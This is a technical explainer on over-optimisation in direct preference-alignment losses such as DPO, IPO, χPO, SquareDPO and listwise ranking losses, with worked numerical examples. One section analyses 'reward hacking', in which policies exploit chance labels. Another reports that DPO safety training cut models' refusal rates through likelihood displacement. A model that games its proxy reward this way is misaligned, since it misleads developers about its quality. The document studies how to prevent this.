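Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both use a reward model to score responses that nobody has ranked. Direct alignment instead trains the policy on a fixed set of ranked responses, without generating or scoring new ones. The policy can still get worse, because changing the probability of a ranked response also changes the probabilities of unranked ones, and the loss does not depend on the quality of the unranked responses.

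### Decline within a single pass through the data

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared three losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the first systematic study of this decline. All three losses depend on the margin m, the difference between the winner's and loser's implicit rewards, divided by β. The margin measures how far the policy has shifted towards the winner of a pair since training began.

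In this notation the DPO loss is −log σ(βm). Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (βm − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − βm), which is zero once βm reaches 1.

The researchers used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised training on summaries of Reddit posts, they trained each model for one pass, or epoch, through 92,000 comparisons of summaries. They repeated this with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

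Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as smaller values of β let the policy move further from the reference policy. Longer training had a similar effect. With loose KL settings, most runs of the largest model did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then lost quality as their KL divergence kept growing. By then they had seen about 23,000 comparisons, each only once, so repeated passes over the same data cannot explain the decline. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters showed similar curves on a different set of comparisons.

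Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it.

IPO kept the policy closer to the reference at the same β and declined less than DPO or SLiC. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the others and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference, but their proxy was a separate model of fixed size. In direct alignment the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so increasing the size of the policy also increases the size of the proxy.

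Response length explained part of the over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward, and found the strongest relationship in small models and at small KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. But adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The penalty also lowered the win rate at low KL divergence.

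A developer cannot find the peak in win rate from the usual training statistics. Under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ordering pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss did not predict the win rate any better.

### Margins without an upper limit

Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO in 2023, identified a weakness in the DPO loss. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin m grows, even after it has dropped to 0.007 at βm = 5, and never reaches a minimum. If all the labels for a pair agree, the loss therefore favours an infinite margin whatever the value of β. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the argument, DPO then fits the preferences at the expense of the KL penalty.

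Training a reward model on the same pair also pushes its two scores apart. But training stops at some finite gap, and the KL penalty then limits how far that gap can move the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' view that removing the learned reward model also removes an important source of regularisation.

IPO starts from a different objective. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a response from some fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, even a unanimous preference offers only a limited reward for moving away from the reference. The resulting loss is

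(m − 1/(2τ))².

This is the earlier form of the loss with β = 2τ, apart from a constant factor. Once the margin reaches 1/(2τ), increasing it further raises the loss.

The DPO and IPO losses differ most when labels are nearly unanimous. If a share p of readers prefers response A to response B, DPO's best margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β, while IPO's is (2p − 1)/(2τ). With β = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases DPO's best margin from about 4.4 to 9.2, but IPO's only from 4.0 to 4.9.

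| Readers who prefer A | Best margin under DPO (nats) | Best margin under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so DPO treats a pair on which readers would split 60 to 40 as if the preference were unanimous. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that Azar and colleagues showed that DPO overfitted on a small synthetic problem and IPO did not.

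*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can meet a fixed margin and still favour the worse response. This can happen with IPO because it measures the margin from the reference policy's preference. If the reference policy favours the worse response by 7 nats and the target margin is 5, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still favours the worse response by 2 nats.

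Unlimited margins also cannot fully explain the decline. SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once βm reaches 1, yet it over-optimised about as much as DPO in the Pythia experiments. SLiC, DPO and IPO all constrain only the difference between two responses, so a policy can satisfy any of these objectives while moving the probabilities of both responses far from their reference values.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

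Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues make this precise by writing each comparison as a vector. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y_1, y_2 and y_3. The comparison y_1 ≻ y_2 becomes q = (1, −1, 0), with 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for any response not in the pair. Let u be the vector of the responses' log ratios, log(π/π_ref). The margin is then q · u, and the loss depends on the policy only through such products.

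Suppose two readers disagree, so the data contain both y_1 ≻ y_2 and y_2 ≻ y_1. The vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the total DPO loss is

−log σ(β(u_1 − u_2)) − log σ(β(u_2 − u_1)).

The loss reaches its minimum of 1.39 when u_1 = u_2. Adding the same number to u_1 and u_2 does not change it, and it does not depend on u_3. If the reference policy gives y_1 and y_2 equal probability, every policy of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) with p above zero minimises the loss. At one extreme is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The paper also lists the other extreme, (0, 0, 1), as a minimum, though strictly it is only a limit, because the log ratios of y_1 and y_2 are undefined when their probabilities are zero.

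On the bread prompt, if two readers disagree about A and B, any policy that keeps the probabilities of A and B in their original ratio of 2 to 5 minimises the loss. The reference policy does this, but so does a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.002 to A, 0.005 to B and 0.993 to C, and therefore gives the wrong answer, C, more than 99% of the time.

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not rule this policy out, because any policy π is the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem for the reward β log(π/π_ref). The bad policy is therefore optimal for a reward that is very high for C, and nothing readers have said about C contradicts that reward.

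Disagreement matters in this example only because it gives the DPO loss a minimum. With a single label, both log ratios can still shift by the same amount without changing the margin. Ranking more responses per prompt would include more of them in the loss, but their log ratios could still all shift together.

A loss that allows a bad policy may not lead to one in training. To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They trained it first on three example paths, then on one comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, often to just a few of them. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results. One comparison is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

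### When preferred responses become less likely

Training can improve the loss while making preferred responses less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. For example, if the preferred response's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected response's falls from 0.20 to 0.01, the log-probability margin between them grows by 2.3 nats, and 0.29 of the probability moves to other responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

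Some displacement is normal because developers often begin with supervised training on the preferred responses, which makes those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average log ratio of policy to reference probability on these responses is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In the Pythia experiments, win rates first rose as this average fell and declined only later. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not by itself show that over-optimisation has begun.

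Razin and colleagues show that displacement can be catastrophic even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained three models to say whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next word as another, and a word's score is the dot product of the two. Training on a pair pushes the text vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning.

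Suppose the first coordinate measures denial and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training moves in the direction of "No" minus "Never", or (−0.2, −1). A step of one unit changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, ten steps reduce "No" to 0.13 and raise "Yes" to 0.87. The example keeps the word vectors fixed, whereas real training changes them too.

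For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If S_w is the sum of these vectors over the winner's words and S_l the sum over the loser's, the score is S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖². They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Winners lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

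The harm was greatest in safety training. The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe requests, and had it write two responses to each. They marked refusals as preferred and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. After DPO, the model refused 33.4% of the requests. A Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

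Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly increases the winner's probability also prevented it, but raised refusals less. Filtering worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more, so the method requires discarding most of the data. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, where displacement is probably benign. Displacement is especially likely to cause harm in safety training because the alternative to a refusal is often compliance.

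### Penalising what the data do not cover

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation comes from current methods using the comparisons inefficiently, rather than from the comparisons containing too little information to avoid it. They argue that the KL penalty too weakly penalises moving to responses that the data barely cover. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, that response adds only 0.1 × log(100,000), or 1.15 nats, to the KL divergence.

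They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of π/π_ref itself instead of its logarithm. The same response contributes 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000 to that average. The choice follows from how a proxy's errors carry over to a new policy. If e(y) is the proxy's error on response y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) e] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref]) × √(E_ref[e²]).

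The first factor measures how much larger the average error can become under the new policy than under the reference policy, and the χ² penalty limits this factor. The second factor is the typical error on the reference policy's responses, which training on comparisons can reduce.

χPO replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π_θ/π_ref, and caps the resulting margin. Under the ideal solution, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. Under a KL penalty, the factor can be as large as exp(R/β). For R/β = 10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000, respectively.

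The new term also discourages the probabilities of the winner and loser from falling together. DPO assigns a margin of 0.69β whether their probability ratios to the reference are 2 and 1 or 0.02 and 0.01. χPO assigns 1.69β in the first case and 0.70β in the second, so its loss is lower when the winner stays probable.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's performance can depend on how well the data cover every policy it might produce. The proof assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not in general give the same guarantee, even though that term helped in the refusal experiments.

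A related remedy targets displacement. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) consider penalties of the form Σ π_ref f(π/π_ref), where f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. They show that, because the loss involves only ranked responses, minimising it also solves a problem whose penalty ignores unranked responses. If some unranked response has at least as high a reward as the ranked ones, the best policy there gives each ranked response at most t* times its reference probability, where t* is the value that minimises f. This value is 1/e, or about 0.37, for DPO and about 0.57 for χPO.

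Their method, SquareDPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, so the argument that training must lower response probabilities no longer applies. Placing the minimum at 1 or above is necessary to avoid displacement, but they have not proved it sufficient. The implicit reward becomes β(log t)/t, so the effective β is β/t, which grows as a response loses probability.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, and GPT-4 compared the results with the untuned model.

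| Epochs | SquareDPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Performance declined sharply under DPO and slightly under χPO, but did not decline under SquareDPO. Displacement followed a similar pattern. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch under DPO, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% under SquareDPO.

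Although SquareDPO's win rate did not decline, it never rose much above 50%, so there was little improvement to lose. This may be partly because both methods used β = 0.01. At that setting, DPO needs a margin of 500 nats to bring the loss on a pair down to 0.007. SquareDPO reaches the same loss when the losing response falls to about 1% of its reference probability and the winning response's probability stays the same, so it puts much less pressure on the policy to keep changing. The researchers chose this β because it is standard for DPO and did not tune it for SquareDPO. Comparing each method's best win rate across many values of β would show whether SquareDPO delays the decline or mainly keeps the policy from changing.

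### Restoring the unranked responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it beats others. The second, which needs no labels, pulls the ratios π/π_ref of different responses towards each other. When the second part covers every possible response, it holds the whole policy near the reference. DPO applies it only to ranked pairs, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall together.

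Including every response would be impossible, so the researchers treat all unranked responses as a single item. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the ranked responses, which takes almost no extra computation. On the bread prompt with two readers who disagree about A and B, the labels cancel, leaving only the pull towards equal ratios, which now covers A, B and the combined item, here just C. Only the reference policy has equal ratios for all three, so the solution that favours C is no longer a minimum.

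The method fixes the combined item's total probability, but training could still move probability within that item from a sensible unranked response to a bad one. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because most unranked responses start with extremely low probabilities.

They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Under DPO with β = 0.1, responses grew much longer during training and the win rate fell substantially. Under the new method, both stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. With a Mistral model and the best β for each method, the gains over DPO were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, the new method's win rate was 20.2% against DPO's 18.4% after a correction for length, and 19.6% against 19.8% without it. The method's clearest advantage was therefore preventing the decline, although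 DPO could already avoid much of it with a well-chosen β.

### Rare responses and unlucky labels

Even when the loss accounts for every response, a policy can learn from a misleading label. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that result. In Type I, a poor response that appears in few comparisons wins by chance, and the policy gives it too much probability. In Type II, a good response that appears in few comparisons loses by chance, and an initially good policy gets worse.

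They prove that DPO, IPO and χPO can suffer from both, though some of the results for IPO and χPO cover only part of the range of settings. In their Type I example with three responses, the policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), about 10%. More data do not remove the risk if the poor response becomes correspondingly rarer in the comparisons. The 10% comes from multiplying the roughly 37% chance that a response expected to appear about once appears exactly once by the 27% chance that a response whose score is 1 point lower wins. This does not contradict the guarantee for χPO, because the comparisons in these examples need not come from the reference policy.

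Their remedy has two parts. The first, POWER, chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward that fits the comparisons. It also replaces the KL penalty with a term that favours spreading probability over many responses. The practical loss divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a supervised term for the preferred response. POWER handles the Type I example, but the researchers prove that it still fails on a Type II example when used alone.

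Dynamic labels address Type II. During training, each label moves gradually towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. If a pair appears often, the policy learns the preference before the label has moved far, but if the pair is rare, the label moves first and the policy stays near its starting point. The proof depends on how often each pair appears, and in language data almost every pair appears only once. The method then works only if similar pairs reinforce one another through shared parameters, which the theorem does not cover.

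Rashidinejad and Tian tested the full method, POWER-DL, on models with 8 billion parameters. In the "base" settings, the comparisons came from existing datasets. In the "instruct" settings, the model wrote its own responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
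|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO in the base settings, where its assumption about the source of the comparisons fails, and slightly better in the instruct settings. IPO's results varied even more: it beat DPO on HelpSteer2 but reached less than half of DPO's win rate in the UltraFeedback base setting. Its resistance to over-optimisation evidently does not guarantee a better policy.

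POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every column, and dynamic labels added two to four points. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, χPO scored 35.8% and POWER-DL 34.8% in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting. Dividing by length may also help on a measure that corrects for length. The win rates measure each policy at the end of training, so they cannot show whether POWER-DL delayed the decline or improved the policy throughout.

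## What each listwise loss asks of the policy

DPO, IPO and SLiC each constrain the difference between two responses. Developers often have longer rankings, because a labeller who has read a prompt can judge several responses to it, and a reward model can score many with little compute. A listwise loss trains on the whole ranking at once. Most listwise losses come from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning used in search engines, where a model scores documents for a query and the engine shows them in order of score. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Each response y_i has a score s_i, which is its implicit reward, and the responses are numbered from y_1, the best in the list, to y_K, the worst.

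*Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023) points out that ranking methods can be insensitive to the absolute values of the scores. This is harmless in search because subtracting 10 from every score leaves the results unchanged. In a language model, the scores are log-probability ratios, so the same subtraction makes the policy almost never generate any of the ranked responses.

Some listwise losses use only the order of the responses, while others also use how good each one is. Liu and colleagues compare a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. An order-only loss treats the two lists identically, although the second is close to a three-way tie. A value-aware loss distinguishes them, but it needs numerical ratings or a reward model, and any error in those numbers affects both the direction in which the policy moves and how far it moves.

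Three properties of a loss matter for over-optimisation: whether it has a finite optimum, which positions in the list it weights most, and what it leaves undetermined. All three follow from the formula, though training may never fully minimise the loss.

### Plackett–Luce DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived a listwise loss alongside pairwise DPO. It is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of the recorded ranking, with implicit rewards as the scores:

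L = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log[ exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_K)) ].

Learning-to-rank researchers call this ListMLE. Its only input is the order.

For the bread ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, equal scores of (0, 0, 0) give a loss of log 3 + log 2 = 1.79. Scores of (1, 0, −1) give 0.72, and (3, 0, −3) give 0.10. Once the order is right, widening the gaps always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite optimum. Pairwise DPO has the same property when every label agrees.

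The policy cannot widen the gaps indefinitely by making A more likely, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference policy writes A 20% of the time and β = 1, A's implicit reward cannot exceed log 5, or about 1.61. Beyond that point the gaps can grow only if B and C become less likely. The loss therefore approaches zero only as the probability of every response except the best approaches zero, even if the second choice is also good.

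With a single ranking per list, the plain loss has no finite optimum. Conflicting rankings of the same list can restore one, and do so exactly when no group of responses always ranks above all the others. Allowing for labelling errors has a similar effect. If a pair's label has a 5% chance of being reversed, the best gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

At each choice in the Plackett–Luce series, a gradient step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the scores of the others still available, each in proportion to its current probability of being chosen. A low-ranked response is passed over several times, and its score is lowered each time. With three responses ranked A, B, C and equal initial scores, the total push is 0.67 up for A, 0.17 up for B and 0.83 down for C. With eight responses, it is 0.88 up for the best and 1.72 down for the worst. The upward push on the best response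 cannot exceed 1, but the initial downward push on the worst grows roughly as the log of the list length, so longer lists put more weight on the bottom of the ranking.

Ties are a problem for this loss because it requires a complete order. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) handles incomplete orders by adding the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit the known comparisons. If no comparison is known, the total is 1 and the loss is zero, so the list has no effect on training. The paper also proves that the Plackett–Luce probability of one response ranking above another has the Bradley–Terry form, so on the bread scores A beats B with probability 0.73 whether or not C is in the list.

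### A variant with an anchor

Preference ranking optimisation (PRO) uses the same series of choices, and Liu and colleagues treat it as equivalent to Plackett–Luce DPO. However, the version trained in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) scores each response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. It also adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the top response. For K responses, the weight on that term is 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for a pair, 0.2 for three responses and 2.45 for eight.

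The supervised term penalises a fall in the top response's probability. However, it does not make optimisation stop at a moderate probability, because the combined loss for a single prompt is lowest when the policy writes the top response every time.

Song and colleagues also propose a value-aware version, which contrasts two responses more strongly when a reward model scores them further apart. Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the first choice, the formula halves the policy's score for B and leaves its scores for A and C unchanged. Lowering all three of the policy's original scores by the same amount then reduces A's scaled score more than B's, so the loss rises. The scaling therefore discourages a general fall in probability, although its stated purpose is to penalise slightly worse responses less.

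### LambdaLoss

LiPO-λ, the method Liu and colleagues recommend, adds up DPO-style losses over all the pairs in a list but gives each pair its own weight:

L = Σ Δ_ij log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

where the sum covers every pair in which response i has a higher label than response j. The weight is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D_i − 1/D_j|.

The gain G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 depends on the response's label ψ_i, which lies between 0 and 1. The discount D_i = log₂(1 + position) depends on where the policy's current scores place the response. Liu and colleagues use a different base for the logarithm, which only rescales the loss. Because a response's position depends on all the other scores, the loss is listwise even though its formula contains only pairs.

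The weight measures how much a standard ranking score would change if the two responses swapped places. It is larger near the top of the ranking. For the same difference in gain, a swap between first and second place counts about 21 times as much as one between seventh and eighth. The weight also grows with the difference in quality. On the two example lists above, with the responses already in the right order, the pair of best and worst responses has about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the near-tie. Pairs with tied labels have zero weight.

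There is still no finite optimum, because once the order is correct the weights stop changing and every pair with unequal labels contributes a term that keeps shrinking as its gap grows. Near-ties separate more slowly than under Plackett–Luce, but with enough training their gaps also grow without limit.

The labels in the main experiments came from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which compared every pair among eight responses. A response's label was its average probability of winning. For responses that humans had ranked, the researchers set each winning probability to 1 or 0. These labels depend only on rank, so they give a value-aware loss no more information than an order-only one.

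### Softmax cross-entropy

Another approach is to give every response a target share and train the policy's scores to match it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call their version InfoNCA. It turns rewards r_i into soft labels p_i, and scores into predicted shares P_i:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α), P_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

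L = −Σ_i p_i log P_i.

The temperature α controls how concentrated the labels are. If the bread responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and α = 0.5, the soft labels are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The gradient with respect to each score is P_i − p_i, the predicted share minus the target. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences: no response's gradient can exceed 1 in magnitude, the gradients sum to zero across the list, and they vanish when the predicted shares match the targets. A response whose predicted share is above its target loses score, even if it is the best in the list.

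If every soft label is positive, the loss is lowest at finite score gaps, with s_i = r_i/α + C, where C is the same for every response in the list. On the bread prompt, scores of (1, 0, −1) reach the minimum loss of 0.83, the entropy of the labels. Stretching them to (3, 0, −3) raises the loss to 1.33, which is higher than the 1.10 for equal scores.

Very low labels can still require large gaps. Liu and colleagues also test a softmax loss that divides each label by the sum of the labels instead of using exponentials. For labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, this loss is lowest when the gap is 0.68 between the first two responses and 3.91 between the last two. A label of exactly zero would make the gap infinite. Lowering α towards zero has the same effect in InfoNCA, because all the weight moves to the best response. The loss then keeps only the first choice of the Plackett–Luce series, which is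 pairwise DPO when there are two responses.

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cross-entropy with a weighted average of several targets. If three responses have target shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for honesty, equal weights give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two responses then tie, so the loss is lowest when the gap between them is zero. A loss that treats a single strict ranking as certain could not represent this tie.

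A finite optimum does not guarantee that training stops before over-optimisation begins. In terms of the policy, the InfoNCA optimum is

log(π_θ/π_ref) = r/(αβ) + constant.

If the list contains every possible response, this optimum is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with αβ as the KL weight. The flawed bread proxy scores A, B and C at 2, 3 and 0. Mean gold reward peaked at 1.10 with a KL weight of 1.17, so a softmax loss with αβ = 0.5 has its optimum beyond the peak, at a gold reward of 1.05. Plackett–Luce trained on the proxy's order, B ≻ A ≻ C, would keep pushing the policy towards always writing B, which has a gold reward of 1.00. The softmax loss's finite optimum limits how far the policy can follow the proxy, but the developer still has to choose that limit.

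### NDCG losses

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is the ranking score behind the LambdaLoss weights. Using the same gains and discounts,

NDCG = (Σ_i G_i/D_i) / (the largest value that any order of the list could achieve).

NDCG equals 1 when the policy's scores put the responses in the right order. In the bread example, where A, B and C have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, swapping A and B lowers NDCG by 0.17, while swapping B and C lowers it by 0.04. The measure is value-aware because the labels affect how much each mistake lowers it, but only mistakes in the order lower it at all.

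*ScoreStop* (2026) notes that NDCG is constant in the scores except where two responses change places. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it cannot directly guide gradient-based training. Every set of correctly ordered scores is an optimum, including (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (300, 0, −300). Unlike Plackett–Luce, exact NDCG does not reward widening the gaps between correctly ordered scores, but it does not prevent this either.

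Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, a method also known as permutative preference alignment, replace NDCG with smooth approximations. In ApproxNDCG, a response's estimated position is

1 + Σ_j σ(a(s_j − s_i)),

summed over the other responses. The researchers set the sharpness a to 25. If one response leads another by an implicit-reward gap of 0.4, the estimate counts the trailing response as ahead by less than 0.0001 of a position. The loss is then almost flat, although strictly it still improves a little as the gap grows.

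Their main method, based on NeuralNDCG, is much less flat at their temperature of 1. It replaces sorting with a table of probabilities that each response occupies each position. When K = 2, the formula simplifies to a constant minus a multiple of σ(s_1 − s_2), the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct order. DPO uses the logarithm of that probability.

The effect of dropping the logarithm depends on whether the order is already right. If the correct response leads by 5 points, the push towards a wider gap is 0.007 under both DPO and NeuralNDCG, before multiplying by NeuralNDCG's constant, so both keep widening the gap in much the same way. If the correct response trails by 5 points, DPO's push is 0.99, while NeuralNDCG's is still 0.007. NeuralNDCG therefore has little effect on a badly misordered pair, which protects the policy from a wrong label but also slows it in correcting a serious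 mistake of its own.

Zhao and colleagues compute NDCG over the whole list by default, but they can also restrict it to the top k positions. With k = 2, the order of the other responses has no effect once the best two are in first and second place.

### Diffusion LAIR

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) presents Diffusion LAIR, a method designed for image generators. These models learn to remove noise from images, and the probability of a finished image is impractical to compute. Diffusion LAIR therefore approximates the log ratio by how much better the tuned model removes noise from an image than the reference model does, and uses this improvement as the score s_i.

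For a list of N images, LAIR computes the same soft labels as InfoNCA and subtracts the average share:

w_i = p_i − 1/N.

The loss is

L = −Σ_i w_i s_i + (λ/N) Σ_i s_i².

The first term raises the scores of images with above-average labels and lowers the rest. The second pulls every score back towards zero, more strongly the further it has moved. Setting the derivative −w_i + 2λs_i/N to zero gives a single finite optimum:

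s_i* = N w_i / (2λ).

For the bread labels of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with λ = 0.5, this gives scores of about 1.00, −0.27 and −0.73. They sum to zero, so the loss fixes the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. With two responses, the optimal gap is (2p_1 − 1)/λ, which matches IPO's optimal margin when λ = 2τ.

At equal scores, LAIR has the same gradient as softmax cross-entropy with the same labels. The two gradients diverge later because LAIR's depends on how far each score has moved from zero, while the cross-entropy gradient depends on the softmax shares. Both losses give the most weight to the responses whose labels are furthest from their targets, usually the top response when the labels are concentrated.

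Longer lists can make LAIR's targets larger. If one response receives the entire label, its target is (N − 1)/(2λ) and every other target is −1/(2λ). Moving from two responses to eight at the same λ therefore raises the first target sevenfold. Wang, Ermon and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to the size of the list for this reason.

Wang, Ermon and colleagues also give an upper limit of N/(2λη) on the KL divergence from the reference model, where η converts scores into log ratios. If all possible images have scores within a range of width R, no image's log ratio can exceed R/η, and neither can the average. But the loss includes only the scored images, so they have to assume that the scores of all other images stay within a similar range. They describe the result as intuition rather than a guarantee. It does not rule out a large shift of probability to unscored images.

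### What the list leaves free

The table gives the value of each loss for the bread prompt, with labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, α = 0.5 for the soft labels and λ = 0.5 for LAIR. It includes NCA, Chen and colleagues' alternative to InfoNCA, which fixes the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. The first row assumes that ties are broken in the order A, B, C.

| Scores of A, B, C | Plackett–Luce | LambdaLoss | 1 − NDCG | Softmax | NCA | LAIR |
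|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.79 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.27 | −0.24 |
| 3, 0, −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| −4, −5, −6 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.83 | 4.45 | 12.26 |

The last row is the second row with 5 subtracted from every score. Plackett–Luce, LambdaLoss, NDCG and softmax cross-entropy do not change, because each depends only on the differences between scores.

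Suppose the ranked answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and unranked answers share the other 0.90. With β = 1, the scores (1, 0, −1) give the three ranked answers a total probability of 11.5%. The scores (−4, −5, −6) give them only 0.08%, and the unranked answers get the rest. Both sets of scores minimise softmax cross-entropy.

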